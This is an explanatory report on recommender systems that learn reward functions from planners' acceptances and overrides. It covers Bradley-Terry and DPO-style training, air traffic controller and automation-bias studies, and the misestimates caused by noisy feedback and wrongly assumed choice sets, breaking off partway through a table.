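# Recommenders that learn from a planner's accepted and rejected choices: how they drift, what they learn by mistake, and how to oversee them

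## What is a recommender that learns from a planner's choices?

A recommender that learns from a planner's choices is software that proposes a plan to a person, records whether that person accepts it, and uses the record to change what it proposes next. Firms use or are trying out such software for work such as routing deliveries, ordering stock and repairing computer networks. Someone who rejects a plan usually has a reason, and software that learns the reason should propose a better plan next time. But the software records only the decision, not the reason for it, and people reject plans for bad reasons as well as good ones.

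The planner is the person who decides on a plan and is responsible for it. The recommender is software that proposes one or more plans to the planner.

### Who the planners are

Few of these people have "planner" in their job title. A dispatcher at a haulage firm decides which truck goes where. A stock planner at a retailer decides how much of each product to order, and when. In air traffic, the planners range from people who organise flights months or years ahead to the controllers who handle aircraft on the day. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, point out that these planners bear the ultimate responsibility for safety, whatever tools they use. Gaikwad and Doke (2025), in *NPO*, describe a recommender called Network Performance Optimizer (NPO), which advises engineers at very large data centres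 who must decide whether to take a degraded link out of service or leave it carrying traffic.

Planners vary greatly in how much time they have to consider a recommendation. Staff who distribute air traffic across sectors of airspace can start up to seven days ahead, which according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues leaves ample time to review what the software recommends. A rail dispatcher rerouting trains around a blocked line has much less time. This difference matters when training on acceptances, because an acceptance after an hour's study can look the same in a database as one after a glance.

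### Why firms let software learn from them

Most planning software works by optimisation. Someone writes down the costs and the rules, and a program called a solver searches for the cheapest plan that breaks none of the rules. But the written costs and rules leave out much of what makes a plan workable.

In *Learn-n-Route*, Canoy, Bucarey and colleagues (2021) worked with a small transport company whose route planners knew, for example, where drivers could best stop for lunch, which customers to serve early or late, and which drivers could take on extra stops. Software that minimises kilometres doesn't have this information, so the plans it calculates as optimal are annoying to use in practice. An earlier paper on the same problem, *Vehicle routing by learning from historical solutions* (Canoy and Guns, 2019), reports that planners "heavily modify" the software's routes or instead edit an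 old plan that once worked.

The same thing happens in Canadian forestry, where planners send about 110 trucks to collect logs from forest blocks and deliver them to mills. *Learning Implicit Feasibility Constraints for Real-World Routing and Scheduling* (Abdellaoui, Boufous and colleagues, 2026) lists the unwritten rules that the planners said they applied most often. They are quite mundane: certain trucks cannot visit a certain block, certain mills take no deliveries after a certain hour, and one group of trucks must not serve two particular groups of blocks on the same day.

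A firm can sometimes add these rules to the software itself. But adding a rule to an optimisation model takes mathematical skills that planners rarely have, and the rules change with the season, so somebody would have to keep updating them. A planner with a van waiting will often find it quicker to fix the plan by hand. If the software could learn the rule from that fix, the firm wouldn't need to model it, and the planner could stop making the same correction every week.

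Abdellaoui and colleagues acknowledge that planners make corrections locally and under time pressure, without a view of the whole plan, so a correction that solves one problem may create a larger one elsewhere. The firm wants the software to learn the mill's closing hour, but not a fix that somebody improvised at ten to six in the morning. The software receives both in the same form, as a difference between the plan it proposed and the plan the planner ran.

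### The loop, at one depot

An invented example helps to keep the steps separate. A depot has nine vans and about 35 stops a day, roughly the size of the operation that Canoy and colleagues studied for most of their nine months there. Each morning the depot planner receives a delivery plan described by two features: the total hours of late delivery that the software expects across all customers, and whether the drivers keep their usual areas. Real systems use many more features (the forestry software attaches 15 numbers to every trip that a truck might make), but two are enough to show most of what can go wrong.

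The loop begins with a situation, which on Tuesday morning is the orders that came in overnight, the working vans and the drivers on shift. The recommender uses this to compute a proposed plan. Suppose the plan keeps expected lateness down to an hour and a half by moving two drivers out of their usual areas.

The planner can then accept or reject the plan. If she replaces it with another plan, that is an override. On this Tuesday she overrides it by giving both drivers their old areas back, even though her plan has three hours of expected lateness.

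The software then adds an entry to the choice log, which records what the recommender showed, the situation, and what the planner accepted, rejected or changed. A good entry for Tuesday would hold the orders, the vans and drivers, the proposed plan and the plan that the planner ran instead. Gaikwad and Doke describe entries that also include the time, the engineer's identity and an explanation. Many firms record much less. The forestry planners adjusted their plans continuously and did not always log the changes, and the data did not show whether a change reflected a standing rule or a one-off response to a closed road.

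After the log entry comes the update. Either at once or on some regular schedule, a training program goes through the log and adjusts the recommender. In the systems of most interest here, it adjusts a reward function: a rule that gives each plan a number, higher for plans the system should prefer. The depot's reward function could be as simple as this:

reward = *w* × (1 if drivers keep their usual areas, 0 if they do not) − (hours of late delivery)

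The weight *w* is the number of hours of lateness worth accepting to keep the drivers where they are. Suppose the recommender started the week with *w* = 1. The plan it proposed on Tuesday then scores 0 − 1.5 = −1.5, and the planner's replacement scores 1 − 3 = −2, so the recommender ranks the two plans in the opposite order from the planner. If *w* is 2, the proposed plan still scores −1.5, but the replacement scores −1. The replacement scores higher whenever *w* is above 1.5, so training the recommender to fit Tuesday's override will increase *w*.

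This inference is sensible if the planner chose by weighing lateness against familiar areas. But she may have overridden the recommendation because one of the two drivers had a medical appointment near his usual area. In that case the override had nothing to do with areas in general, and the training program cannot detect this from two features.

On Wednesday the recommender uses the new weight for its next proposal, and it ranks plans that keep drivers in place first more often. The planner's responses to those plans go into the log, and the program trains on them. By the end of the month, she is responding to plans that her own earlier responses helped select. This is why the process is called a loop, and it doesn't happen with an ordinary dataset.

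Planners can do more than accept or reject a single plan. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe one form of joint work in which the software gives specific advice that the person can accept, reject or modify. They also describe GridOptions, one of the first AI-based tools to reach a power-grid control room. It shows operators a range of plans for relieving overloaded lines, with the evidence for and against each, and the operator picks one. Its designers chose this format partly because they worried that people rely too much or too little on a single recommendation. The format also matters for training, because each pick comes with a list of the alternatives the operator passed over.

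By Tuesday evening the firm can count how late the vans really ran, but the loop described so far doesn't use this count. The count is an outcome measure, which means it measures how the plan turned out (its cost, lateness or safety), independent of whether the planner liked it. It is easy to confuse with the first feature of the plan, because both are in hours of lateness, but the feature is a forecast that the planner sees in the morning. A firm can include outcomes in the training, but the loop will run smoothly on acceptances and overrides alone.

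### How this differs from recommending films

Film and shopping sites have been learning from what people accept and reject for much longer than recommenders for planners have. There are several reasons to doubt that their methods carry over directly to planning.

Someone who turns down a film is choosing for herself, and there is hardly a better authority on whether she would have enjoyed it. The depot planner chooses on behalf of customers, drivers and an employer, and she can be wrong about whether a plan serves them. Her approval is therefore only evidence that it does, though it may be very good evidence.

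The firm can also sometimes find out whether the planner was wrong, by checking whether deliveries arrived late or shelves ran empty. Gaikwad and Doke, for instance, report the average time to repair a fault as well as the number of overrides. Such outcomes give planning firms a check on their recommenders that film sites mostly lack. But a firm sees only the outcome of the plan it ran, so if the planner rejects a proposed delivery schedule, the firm never learns how late the vans would have been under it.

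Recommenders for planners also have far less data to learn from than a system like Cursor Tab, a coding assistant that predicts a programmer's next edit and is trained on which suggestions programmers accept and reject. Cursor Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). The transport company gave Canoy and colleagues 201 daily plans in nine months. The large forestry firm's operations yielded 192 weekly plans in four years, and NPO received 16 overrides in a year. With so little data, a single planner's quirks do not average out, and a depot with one planner has no other planners' choices to offset them.

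*Data sparse inference of operator spatial reward models in uncertain environments* (Ray, Pandey and Ahmed, 2026) describes an interface for directing search-and-rescue drones. The software uses a few sketches and instructions from the operator to infer how much they care about searching each part of the map. Ray, Pandey and Ahmed note that most existing methods for inferring preferences rely on previous data of the kind that accumulates around news articles or food recommendations. Search-and-rescue incidents differ too much from one another to rely on such data, and the operator may add a feature partway through, such as a new search area, that appears in no earlier data. The interface therefore asks for a small amount of richer input at the time of the mission. They tested it with ten public-safety experts who had a median of 13.5 years' experience. A depot's work is far more repetitive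 than mountain rescue, so its past data are more useful, but it too can lack relevant data when it takes on a new customer or can no longer use a bridge.

### What can go wrong

Four failures matter most. Drift is a gradual change in what the recommender proposes that no change in the goal justifies, as when the depot's plans allow more lateness each month although the firm cares about punctuality as much as ever. The recommender can also learn a habit, which is a choice the planner repeats from custom, whether or not it still serves the goal, such as sending the same driver to the same area years after the road layout changed. It can learn a shortcut, which is a choice that saves the planner effort or blame at the expense of the plan's stated goal, such as approving whichever plan will lead to the fewest phone calls from drivers. Finally, the planner's own judgement can change, so that after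 enough mornings using the recommender she no longer notices a plan she would once have rejected.

None of these necessarily shows up as a rise in rejections. A recommender that has learned the planner's habits will probably please her more than one that has not.

There is little evidence on how often these things happen in practice, because long-run studies of planners working with a recommender that trains on their own choices are scarce. Some of the work introduced above comes from planner-facing systems, but each piece covers only part of the loop. Canoy and colleagues used real plans from a working company, but their software learned from finished plans, not from acceptances or rejections. Abdellaoui and colleagues also studied real operations, but the firm's records of manual changes were unusable for training. They instead constructed the adjusted plans themselves from rules the planners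 had described, and the planners then confirmed that the results looked realistic. Gaikwad and Doke come closest to covering the whole loop in a planning setting. Their override counts and repair times come from deployment, but the curves showing the system learning come from a simulation.

The most complete working example is the coding assistant, which retrains on acceptances and rejections several times a day. It is only a related system, though, because a programmer accepting a few lines of code is not in the position of a planner answering for a day's deliveries. The drone study is also related evidence. The case for slow effects such as drift rests largely on simulation, theory and related systems like these. There is little long-run experience to study yet in power-grid control rooms, where AI-based decision support is "still in its infancy", according to Leyli-abadi and colleagues.

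## How are accepted and rejected plans turned into a reward function?

The depot planner's override on Tuesday showed which way the weight on familiar areas should move, but not how far. To work that out, the training program needs a formula that links rewards to choices. The formula has to allow for inconsistency, since a planner who sees the same two plans on two mornings may choose differently.

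### Scoring two plans

In the simplest version, a plan's reward is a weighted sum of its features:

r(plan) = *w*₁ × (feature 1) + *w*₂ × (feature 2) + …

The depot's earlier formula had this form, but it fixed the weight of a late hour at −1, so it measured everything in late hours. From here on, the program estimates that weight too.

The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that the planner chooses plan A over plan B as

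P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. If two plans have equal rewards, the planner picks each half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, she picks A 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, she picks A 95% of the time.

Suppose the depot planner faces the same choice 100 times, between a punctual plan and one that is an hour late but otherwise equal, and picks the punctual plan 80 times. Her odds of picking it are 4 to 1. The gap in reward between the two plans under the logistic function is the natural logarithm of those odds, ln 4, or about 1.39. The plans differ only in the late hour, so an hour of lateness lowers the reward by about 1.39.

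That number reflects how consistent she is as well as how much she cares. If she were tired and picked the punctual plan only 65 times, the estimate would fall to 0.62, even if lateness mattered just as much to her. Ratios between weights are easier to interpret. If keeping drivers in their usual areas has a weight of 2.77, it is worth as much to her as avoiding two hours of lateness, whatever the scale of the weights.

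### Finding the weights

Real logs rarely contain the same pair 100 times. They contain pairs that differ in several features at once, and usually no set of weights agrees with every choice. The program therefore looks for the weights under which the recorded choices would have been most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. It takes the probability that the model gave to each choice the planner actually made, adds up the logarithms and reverses the sign:

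loss = − Σ ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The best weights have the smallest loss. For the 100 choices above, a penalty of 1 per late hour gives a loss of 51.3, a penalty of 1.39 gives 50.0 and a penalty of 2 gives 52.7. The program starts from a guess and adjusts it step by step. At a penalty of 1, the model predicts 73 punctual choices, fewer than the 80 in the log, so the program raises the penalty. At 2, the model predicts 88, so the program lowers the penalty.

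In Tuesday's override, the planner accepted an extra hour and a half of lateness to keep her drivers in familiar areas. With a penalty of 1.39 per late hour, the model gives that choice a probability of one in three if familiar areas are worth one late hour, two in three if they are worth two, and almost 1 if they are worth ten. The probability keeps rising with the weight on familiar areas, so the best fit to this single override is an infinitely large weight, which is absurd. The program needs either more choices or a prior, which is a starting assumption about which weights are plausible.

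A depot's log may be too small to give precise weights even without such extremes. If a planner chooses the punctual plan 80 times in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the penalty on a late hour is roughly 0.9 to 1.9. If the planner chooses it 16 times in 20, the proportion is the same but the interval widens to about 0.3 to 2.5.

A reward function can also take a richer form than a weighted sum. *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2023) compared two such forms on three fast-jet tasks: following another jet's path, chasing it and landing. One was a neural network, which can fit complicated preferences but is very hard for a person to read. The other was a reward tree, a branching set of rules such as whether the aircraft is below a certain height. Both used the Bradley-Terry model and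 30 features. The trees were competitive with the networks, which is encouraging for a firm that wants to inspect what its software has learned. But the preferences came from scoring formulas that the researchers wrote themselves, and in the main experiments they contained no mistakes, unlike the preferences of real pilots and planners.

### Choosing among several plans

Some planners see a list of plans, as the grid operators using GridOptions do. The model extends to this case by giving each plan a share of the probability in proportion to e raised to its reward. For three plans,

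P(A) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B) + e^r(C))

With only two plans, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. If the depot's list holds one plan that is on time, one that is an hour late and one that is two hours late, the planner picks them about 76%, 19% and 5% of the time, respectively.

Under this model, the punctual plan stays four times as likely to be chosen as the plan that is an hour late, whatever else is on the list. This assumption fails when the list contains near-duplicates. Suppose the software shows two almost identical punctual plans and one that is an hour late. The planner will probably still choose a punctual plan 80% of the time, but split those choices evenly, so each punctual plan gets 40% and the late plan gets 20%. The odds between either punctual plan and the late one are now 2 to 1, so the program estimates the penalty for an hour's lateness as ln 2, half the correct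 value of ln 4.

### One plan, accepted or rejected

The harder case is the one the depot started with, where the recommender shows a single plan. If the planner accepts it, the log holds no second plan to compare it with. She did compare it with something, though, which was the plan that she would otherwise have made herself. Calling the reward of that plan *c*, the probability of acceptance is

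P(accept) = σ(r − *c*)

If the planner accepts 60% of proposals of a certain kind, *r* − *c* is ln(60/40), or 0.41. The acceptance rate determines only this difference, so *r* could be 0.41 and *c* 0, or *r* could be 5.41 and *c* 5. If the rate climbs to 80%, the difference grows to 1.39, but the reason may be that the proposals got better or that the planner has less time and would now make a worse plan herself.

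In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call all the reward functions that fit the feedback equally well the "feasible set". A program that picks one of these functions may pick the wrong one and then plan badly with it. Lazzati and Metelli propose a more cautious method: choosing the decision that performs best under the least favourable reward function in the set.

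How much harm this does depends on whether *c* varies. If the planner's own plan would be about equally good every day, the program can treat *c* as a constant and still learn the weights from how acceptances fall as the proposed plans get later. But *c* often changes with the same conditions that affect the proposal. On an ordinary morning, the recommender proposes a plan with one late hour, and the planner could make one with none. On a snowy morning, the proposal has four late hours, and her own plan would have three. Both proposals are one late hour worse than her own plan, so she accepts each 20% of the time. A program that treats *c* as a constant will wrongly estimate that she doesn't mind late deliveries, because lateness quadrupled and her acceptance rate stayed the same.

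It helps when the planner overrides a recommendation, because the log then contains the plan she preferred as well as the one she rejected. Acceptances still come without an alternative, so if a program trains only on the pairs from overrides, its data contains only comparisons in which the recommended plan was rejected.

### A general account of feedback as choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a framework that covers all these cases and several others. They developed it for robots, but it also applies to plans. It treats any response from a person as a choice from a set of options, and uses the same formula as for the list of plans above to model the person as tending to choose options with higher reward. To use it, a designer has to specify the choice set and a "grounding function", which matches each option to a plan. The reward function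 can only score plans, and pressing a reject button has no lateness of its own, so the grounding function has to specify which plan the button stands for.

Applied to the depot, the framework gives the following choice sets.

| What the planner does | Name in the framework | Options she is assumed to choose between |
|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two plans on the screen | Comparison | The two plans |
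| Replaces the proposed plan with her own | Improvement | The proposed plan and the replacement |
| Makes a plan from scratch | Demonstration | Every plan she could have made |
| Accepts or rejects, and does nothing more | Reward and punishment | The proposed plan and the plan she expected |
| Halts the plan at midday | Off | Letting the plan run and stopping it where it stands |

On this account, a bare rejection stands for the plan that the person expected. Jeon and colleagues base this on experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. The expected plan replaces *c* in the formula, but the log doesn't contain it either. The framework identifies what is missing but doesn't supply it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who has to guess the choice set may guess wrong and so learn a worse reward function.

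Because every kind of response yields a probability, a program can multiply the probabilities together and fit one reward function to all of them. A depot could combine two years of finished plans with this month's overrides. In the environments that Jeon and colleagues tested, demonstrations were most informative at the start, when the software had little information about the reward, and comparisons were more useful later for fine-tuning.

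Inferring a reward function from a planner's choices requires an assumption about how people choose. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's reward function and their way of choosing from behaviour alone. For example, a planner who doesn't mind lateness and a planner who hates it but misreads the forecast can accept and reject the same plans. The logistic formula resolves this ambiguity by assuming that mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in reward between the options grows.

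### Inferring a reward from a few points on a map

Ray and colleagues built a search-and-rescue interface that uses this kind of model with very little data. It divides the search area into a grid and gives each cell a reward, a weighted sum of features. Six features come from map databases (roads, trails, structures, streams and other flow lines, water bodies and tree cover), and the operator can add more by sketching an area and giving an instruction relative to it, such as "go north of." The operator can also mark points to visit or avoid. The probability that an operator marks a cell to visit is σ(r), the acceptance formula with *c* set to zero.

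Fixing *c* is easier to defend here than at the depot, because the operator labels places as good or bad rather than comparing a finished plan with one of their own. But this also means the study does not show how to learn from accepted and rejected plans.

Two further assumptions help make up for the shortage of data. The model allows a 10% chance that the operator marked a point the wrong way round, which limits how far one such mistake can shift the weights. Each weight also has a prior. The weight starts at zero with wide uncertainty for a map feature, at 1.5 for a feature the operator has sketched, and at 6 for one the operator marks as a priority. The software then calculates the most probable weights given the priors and the points, and how uncertain each weight is.

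The ten public-safety experts used the interface for a search covering about 39 square kilometres of Colorado wilderness. Ray and colleagues compared their method with inverse reinforcement learning, an established method that infers a reward function from examples of behaviour, here flight routes that the experts drew. Their method took an average of 1.7 seconds, versus 14 seconds for inverse reinforcement learning, and needed only 1.6% as many map points, because a drawn route contains many points.

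The evidence that the interface learned the experts' preferences better is weaker. When the experts chose between pairs of ready-made routes, their choices matched the interface's reward function at a rate of 0.57 and the baseline's at 0.49, a difference that could easily be chance among ten people. The interface had a significantly lower error (0.025 against 0.062) on a test in which the experts rated 21 locations. But the error formula divides each mistake by the software's uncertainty estimate, so a method with higher uncertainty estimates gets a better score for the same mistake.

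The experts also said that peaks and ridges were important to their decisions, but the software had no feature for either, so it could not have learned a weight for them directly from any number of marked points. The trial used a single scenario and no live aircraft, so whether the inferred rewards lead to better searches remains untested.

### Training on pairs without a separate reward model

The methods so far produce a reward function, which a solver or another program then uses to find plans. When the recommender is a language model, developers have usually used reinforcement learning for this second stage. The model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting version, called the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a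 method, known as DPO, that trains directly on the chosen and rejected answers. It relies on a short piece of algebra.

Write π(A) for the probability that the model proposes plan A in a given situation, and π_ref(A) for the probability under the reference model. The model that best balances reward against the penalty satisfies

π(A) = π_ref(A) × e^(r(A)/β) / Z

where β is the strength of the penalty and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

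r(A) = β ln(π(A) / π_ref(A)) + β ln Z

Calculating Z would mean summing over every possible plan, which is far too expensive. But Z is the same for all plans in the same situation, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels out. Putting the difference into the maximum-likelihood loss gives the DPO loss for one pair:

loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

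Suppose the reference model proposes each of two plans 10% of the time, and after training the model proposes the chosen plan 20% of the time and the rejected one 5%. One probability has doubled and the other has halved, so with β at 1 the expression inside σ is ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4, which implies that the planner would pick the chosen plan 80% of the time. With β at 0.1, the ratio between the two probabilities would have to change by a factor of about a million, instead of 4, to imply the same preference. A small β therefore lets the model move much further from the reference model to fit the same choices.

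Each training step makes the chosen plan more likely and the rejected plan less likely, with larger steps for pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue, using language models of up to six billion parameters. It did as well as or better than reinforcement learning with a reward model, but none of these tasks involved planning. DPO needs a recommender that assigns a probability to every plan, which a conventional route solver doesn't do. It also gives the depot manager no explicit weight for a late hour to look up and question.

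DPO needs a rejected plan for every chosen one, so it can't use a log of single acceptances and rejections. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) can, because it compares each output with a reference point, the average implied reward of everything the model might currently produce. An output labelled desirable should score above that average and an undesirable one below it. On language models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or exceeded DPO. For the depot, however, it would set the unknown *c* to an average over the software's own proposals, whereas the planner was comparing the proposal with a plan of her own.

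### DevPiolt

Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, used DPO in a recommender that suggests operations for household devices, such as closing the bedroom curtains at night. *DevPiolt* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers built the training pairs from about 9,000 interactions over two weeks. The chosen side of each pair is the operation the user carried out. The developers constructed the rejected side from two rules, based on patterns they noticed in suggestions users had turned down, rather than using those suggestions directly. An operation counts as rejected if the user has never done it within an hour of that time of day, or if it reverses something the user did on the same device in the last ten minutes (two minutes for devices that people switch often, such as lights).

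This supplies the missing alternative, but the model learns the developers' explanation of why people reject suggestions, and the pairs omit any reason the two rules don't cover.

Wang and colleagues tested each stage of training on 4,882 labelled operations, counting how often the model's suggestion exactly matched what the user did. The underlying language model scored 32.0%. Fine-tuning on hand-annotated examples raised the score to 42.4%, and training on users' histories before fine-tuning raised it to 43.6%. DPO added another 0.7 percentage points, bringing it to 44.3%. The test measures how well the model predicts what people do, not whether its suggestions would have served them.

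In live use, DevPiolt served 255,000 users a day for a quarter, and Wang and colleagues report a 29.1% increase in the acceptance rate. That figure is for the whole system, which also withholds suggestions with confidence scores below a threshold. Withholding them raises the acceptance rate by itself, so the live result doesn't show how much the training on pairs contributed. The users were also householders rather than planners.

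## What does an acceptance or a rejection say about what the planner wants?

The formulas in the last section treat a choice as evidence of what the planner wants, made less reliable by random mistakes. We have to test how good that evidence is, for example by offering people plans they had already chosen for themselves and counting how many they accept. Researchers have run such a test on air traffic controllers in a simulator.

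### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) first reported the experiment, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the full results. Sixteen controllers from the Shannon control centre in Ireland took part. Each scenario lasted two minutes and contained two aircraft on course to pass too close together, which controllers call a conflict. In the first week, the controllers resolved the conflicts by hand, turning an aircraft or changing its speed.

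In the fourth week, the controllers worked the same traffic again, which the researchers had disguised by rotating the map and renaming the waypoints. This time the software appeared to suggest a solution, and the controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject it. Half the suggestions were actually replays of the controller's own solution, and the other half were a colleague's solution, which was different but also safe. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own work.

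The controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average against 5.9. So it matters whether a suggestion fits the person receiving it. But the controllers still rejected a quarter of the replays of their own solutions (64 of 256).

An analyst who had only the log could learn very little from a single acceptance about whether the suggestion matched the controller's own earlier choice. Half of all the suggestions were replays of the controller's earlier choices, compared with 57% of the accepted ones (192 of 337). A rejection was slightly more informative, since 63% of the rejected suggestions came from colleagues.

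The amount of traffic affected acceptance almost as much as the origin of the solution. Controllers accepted 74.6% of suggestions in busy scenarios and 57.0% in quiet ones. Westin thinks controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the suggestions. Their own alternative, the unknown *c* of the last section, may also have been worse when they had less time to think of one. The busy and quiet scenarios used different conflicts, which may explain some of the gap.

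### Why reject your own solution?

The same group ran a follow-up with 14 Swedish participants, five of them experienced controllers and nine trainees. It tested three possible explanations: that controllers are inconsistent over time, that they distrust advice from a machine, and that the display made the suggestions hard to understand.

*Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) measured consistency by giving each participant the same conflict four times, mixed in with other scenarios to hide the repetition. The two aircraft approached each other at right angles and at the same speed, so neither was the obvious one to move. Eight of the 14 participants turned one aircraft twice and the other twice. Six varied the timing of their intervention by 22 to 35 seconds.

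Participants looked steadier when the researchers compared solutions by whether the turned aircraft went behind or in front of the other one. In Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), 11 of the 14 participants made the same choice at least three times out of four, but about nine would do so if they all chose by tossing a coin. Ten participants were consistent in all four repetitions under at least one of the researchers' four ways of describing a solution. This is better evidence of a stable style, although having four descriptions to try also makes chance matches more likely.

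How consistent a person looks therefore depends on which features the software records. A depot planner may not care which van takes an extra stop, as long as no driver finishes after six. If the software records van numbers but not finishing times, her choices will look random in the data.

Westin and colleagues tested for distrust by telling the five experienced controllers that the advice came from another controller in one session and from automation in the other. The result was inconclusive because the controllers accepted 19 of the 20 suggestions, leaving only one rejection to explain. In questionnaires, they leaned towards the human source and rated its solutions as closer to their own, even though both sources' solutions were the same. The trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's, a difference that could easily be due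 to chance. They also tried two versions of the display, but the version made no difference to acceptance.

The follow-up did not establish why controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions. Inconsistency is the most plausible cause, but the controllers had also practised since the first week and may have found something better. Westin and colleagues also describe the original replays as a mix of exact copies and averages over a controller's several solutions, so some of the "own" solutions that controllers rejected may not have been quite what they had done.

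### What this means for a choice log

Based on the figures from Shannon, a controller would accept 75% of the recommendations from a system that perfectly reproduced their past decisions. A firm that sees one rejection in four shouldn't conclude that its software has learned the planner's preferences incorrectly, or retrain it on each rejection as though the planner had revealed a new preference.

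The noise also makes learning slow. A firm would need about 100 suggestions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 75.0% and 56.6%, at the usual 5% significance level. At one plan a day, a depot would need about 200 days to detect that its planner prefers her own style of plan to a colleague's.

The busy scenarios suggest that planners may accept more when they are rushed, so the noise may be related to other things in the log. If the depot's recommender happens to propose familiar areas mostly on busy mornings, the program will attribute acceptances caused by the rush to the familiar areas. More data from similar mornings won't correct this. If the noise were unrelated to anything else in the log, the program would estimate weights that were too small but in roughly the right proportions, and the main problem would be the need for more data.

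These results come from simulators with simplified traffic and an experimental display, and nobody trained a recommender on the controllers' answers. A working planner with an hour to study a proposal may be more consistent than a controller with 15 seconds.

### Accepting without agreeing

Two of the five experienced controllers in the follow-up said they had accepted suggestions they disagreed with. One participant explained that there was "no reason to distrust them." An acceptance like this shows that the plan was tolerable, but the training program counts it as a preference.

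Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. An answer counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA test. In 67 of the 560 assessments made with the AI, the expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

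Rosbach and colleagues report this as an automation bias rate of 7%, or 38 of all 560 assessments. The rate must be higher among the relevant cases, where the expert was right at first and the AI was wrong. But no group repeated the task without the AI, so in some of the 38 the experts may simply have disagreed with their own earlier answers two weeks later, as the controllers seem to have done. The AI improved accuracy on average.

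The same experiment measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a figure one has been given. In their final estimates, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Giving the AI's estimate some weight is sensible, since averaging two independent estimates often improves on both. But that weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48 when the experts had a ten-second countdown. The AI led them from a correct answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without.

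Anchoring could affect overrides as well as acceptances. A depot planner who starts from the proposed plan and moves two stops may end up with a plan quite different from the one she would have made from scratch. The log would then record her edited plan as the one she wanted, even though part of it came from the recommender.

Rejecting a plan also takes effort, especially if the software requires a replacement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The workers believed an AI system had extracted the figures, but the researchers had chosen them by hand and planted errors. Half only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to correct them.

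The workers who had to enter a figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. They also changed fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for other factors. If planners behave the same way, a firm that demands a replacement plan with every rejection will get fewer careless rejections but more acceptances of plans the planner objects to.

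The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of figures with a simple slip, such as two swapped digits, but only 31% of those that broke a definition in the instructions. Offering a bonus to the most accurate workers made no difference, and neither did showing them three wrong figures at the start. Workers with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptical ones.

Online workers have little at stake in the answer, so these rates may not carry over to planners. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter tested experts on tasks from their own field, as did three of the nine, which found much weaker effects. Rates also differ between groups doing the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US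 Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and found that people switched to an AI system's wrong answer in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. A firm therefore can't apply a correction factor from this literature to its own log.

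### When the software assumes the wrong alternatives

The software can also be wrong about which options the planner considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

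The probability of a choice depends on the whole choice set, so a program that assumes the wrong options will fit the wrong weights.

This can go badly wrong. Suppose that every morning the recommender proposes a plan that uses a bridge near the depot and has one late hour. The planner can replace it with a plan that takes the long way round and has two late hours. When the bridge is open, she picks the proposed plan 80% of the time, which as before means that a late hour lowers the reward by 1.39. But the bridge is closed to vans on 70 mornings out of 100, and the recommender has no data on the closures. On those mornings, her only alternative to the long way round is to wait for the bridge to reopen, which means five late hours, so she takes the long way round every time.

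The log now shows 24 mornings on which she accepted the plan with one late hour and 76 on which she replaced it with a plan that had two. A program that assumes she could have run either plan every morning will conclude that a late hour *raises* the reward by ln(76/24), or 1.15. The sign is wrong, and collecting more data makes the program surer of it:

| Mornings in the log | Estimated effect of a late hour on the reward | 95% confidence interval | True effect |
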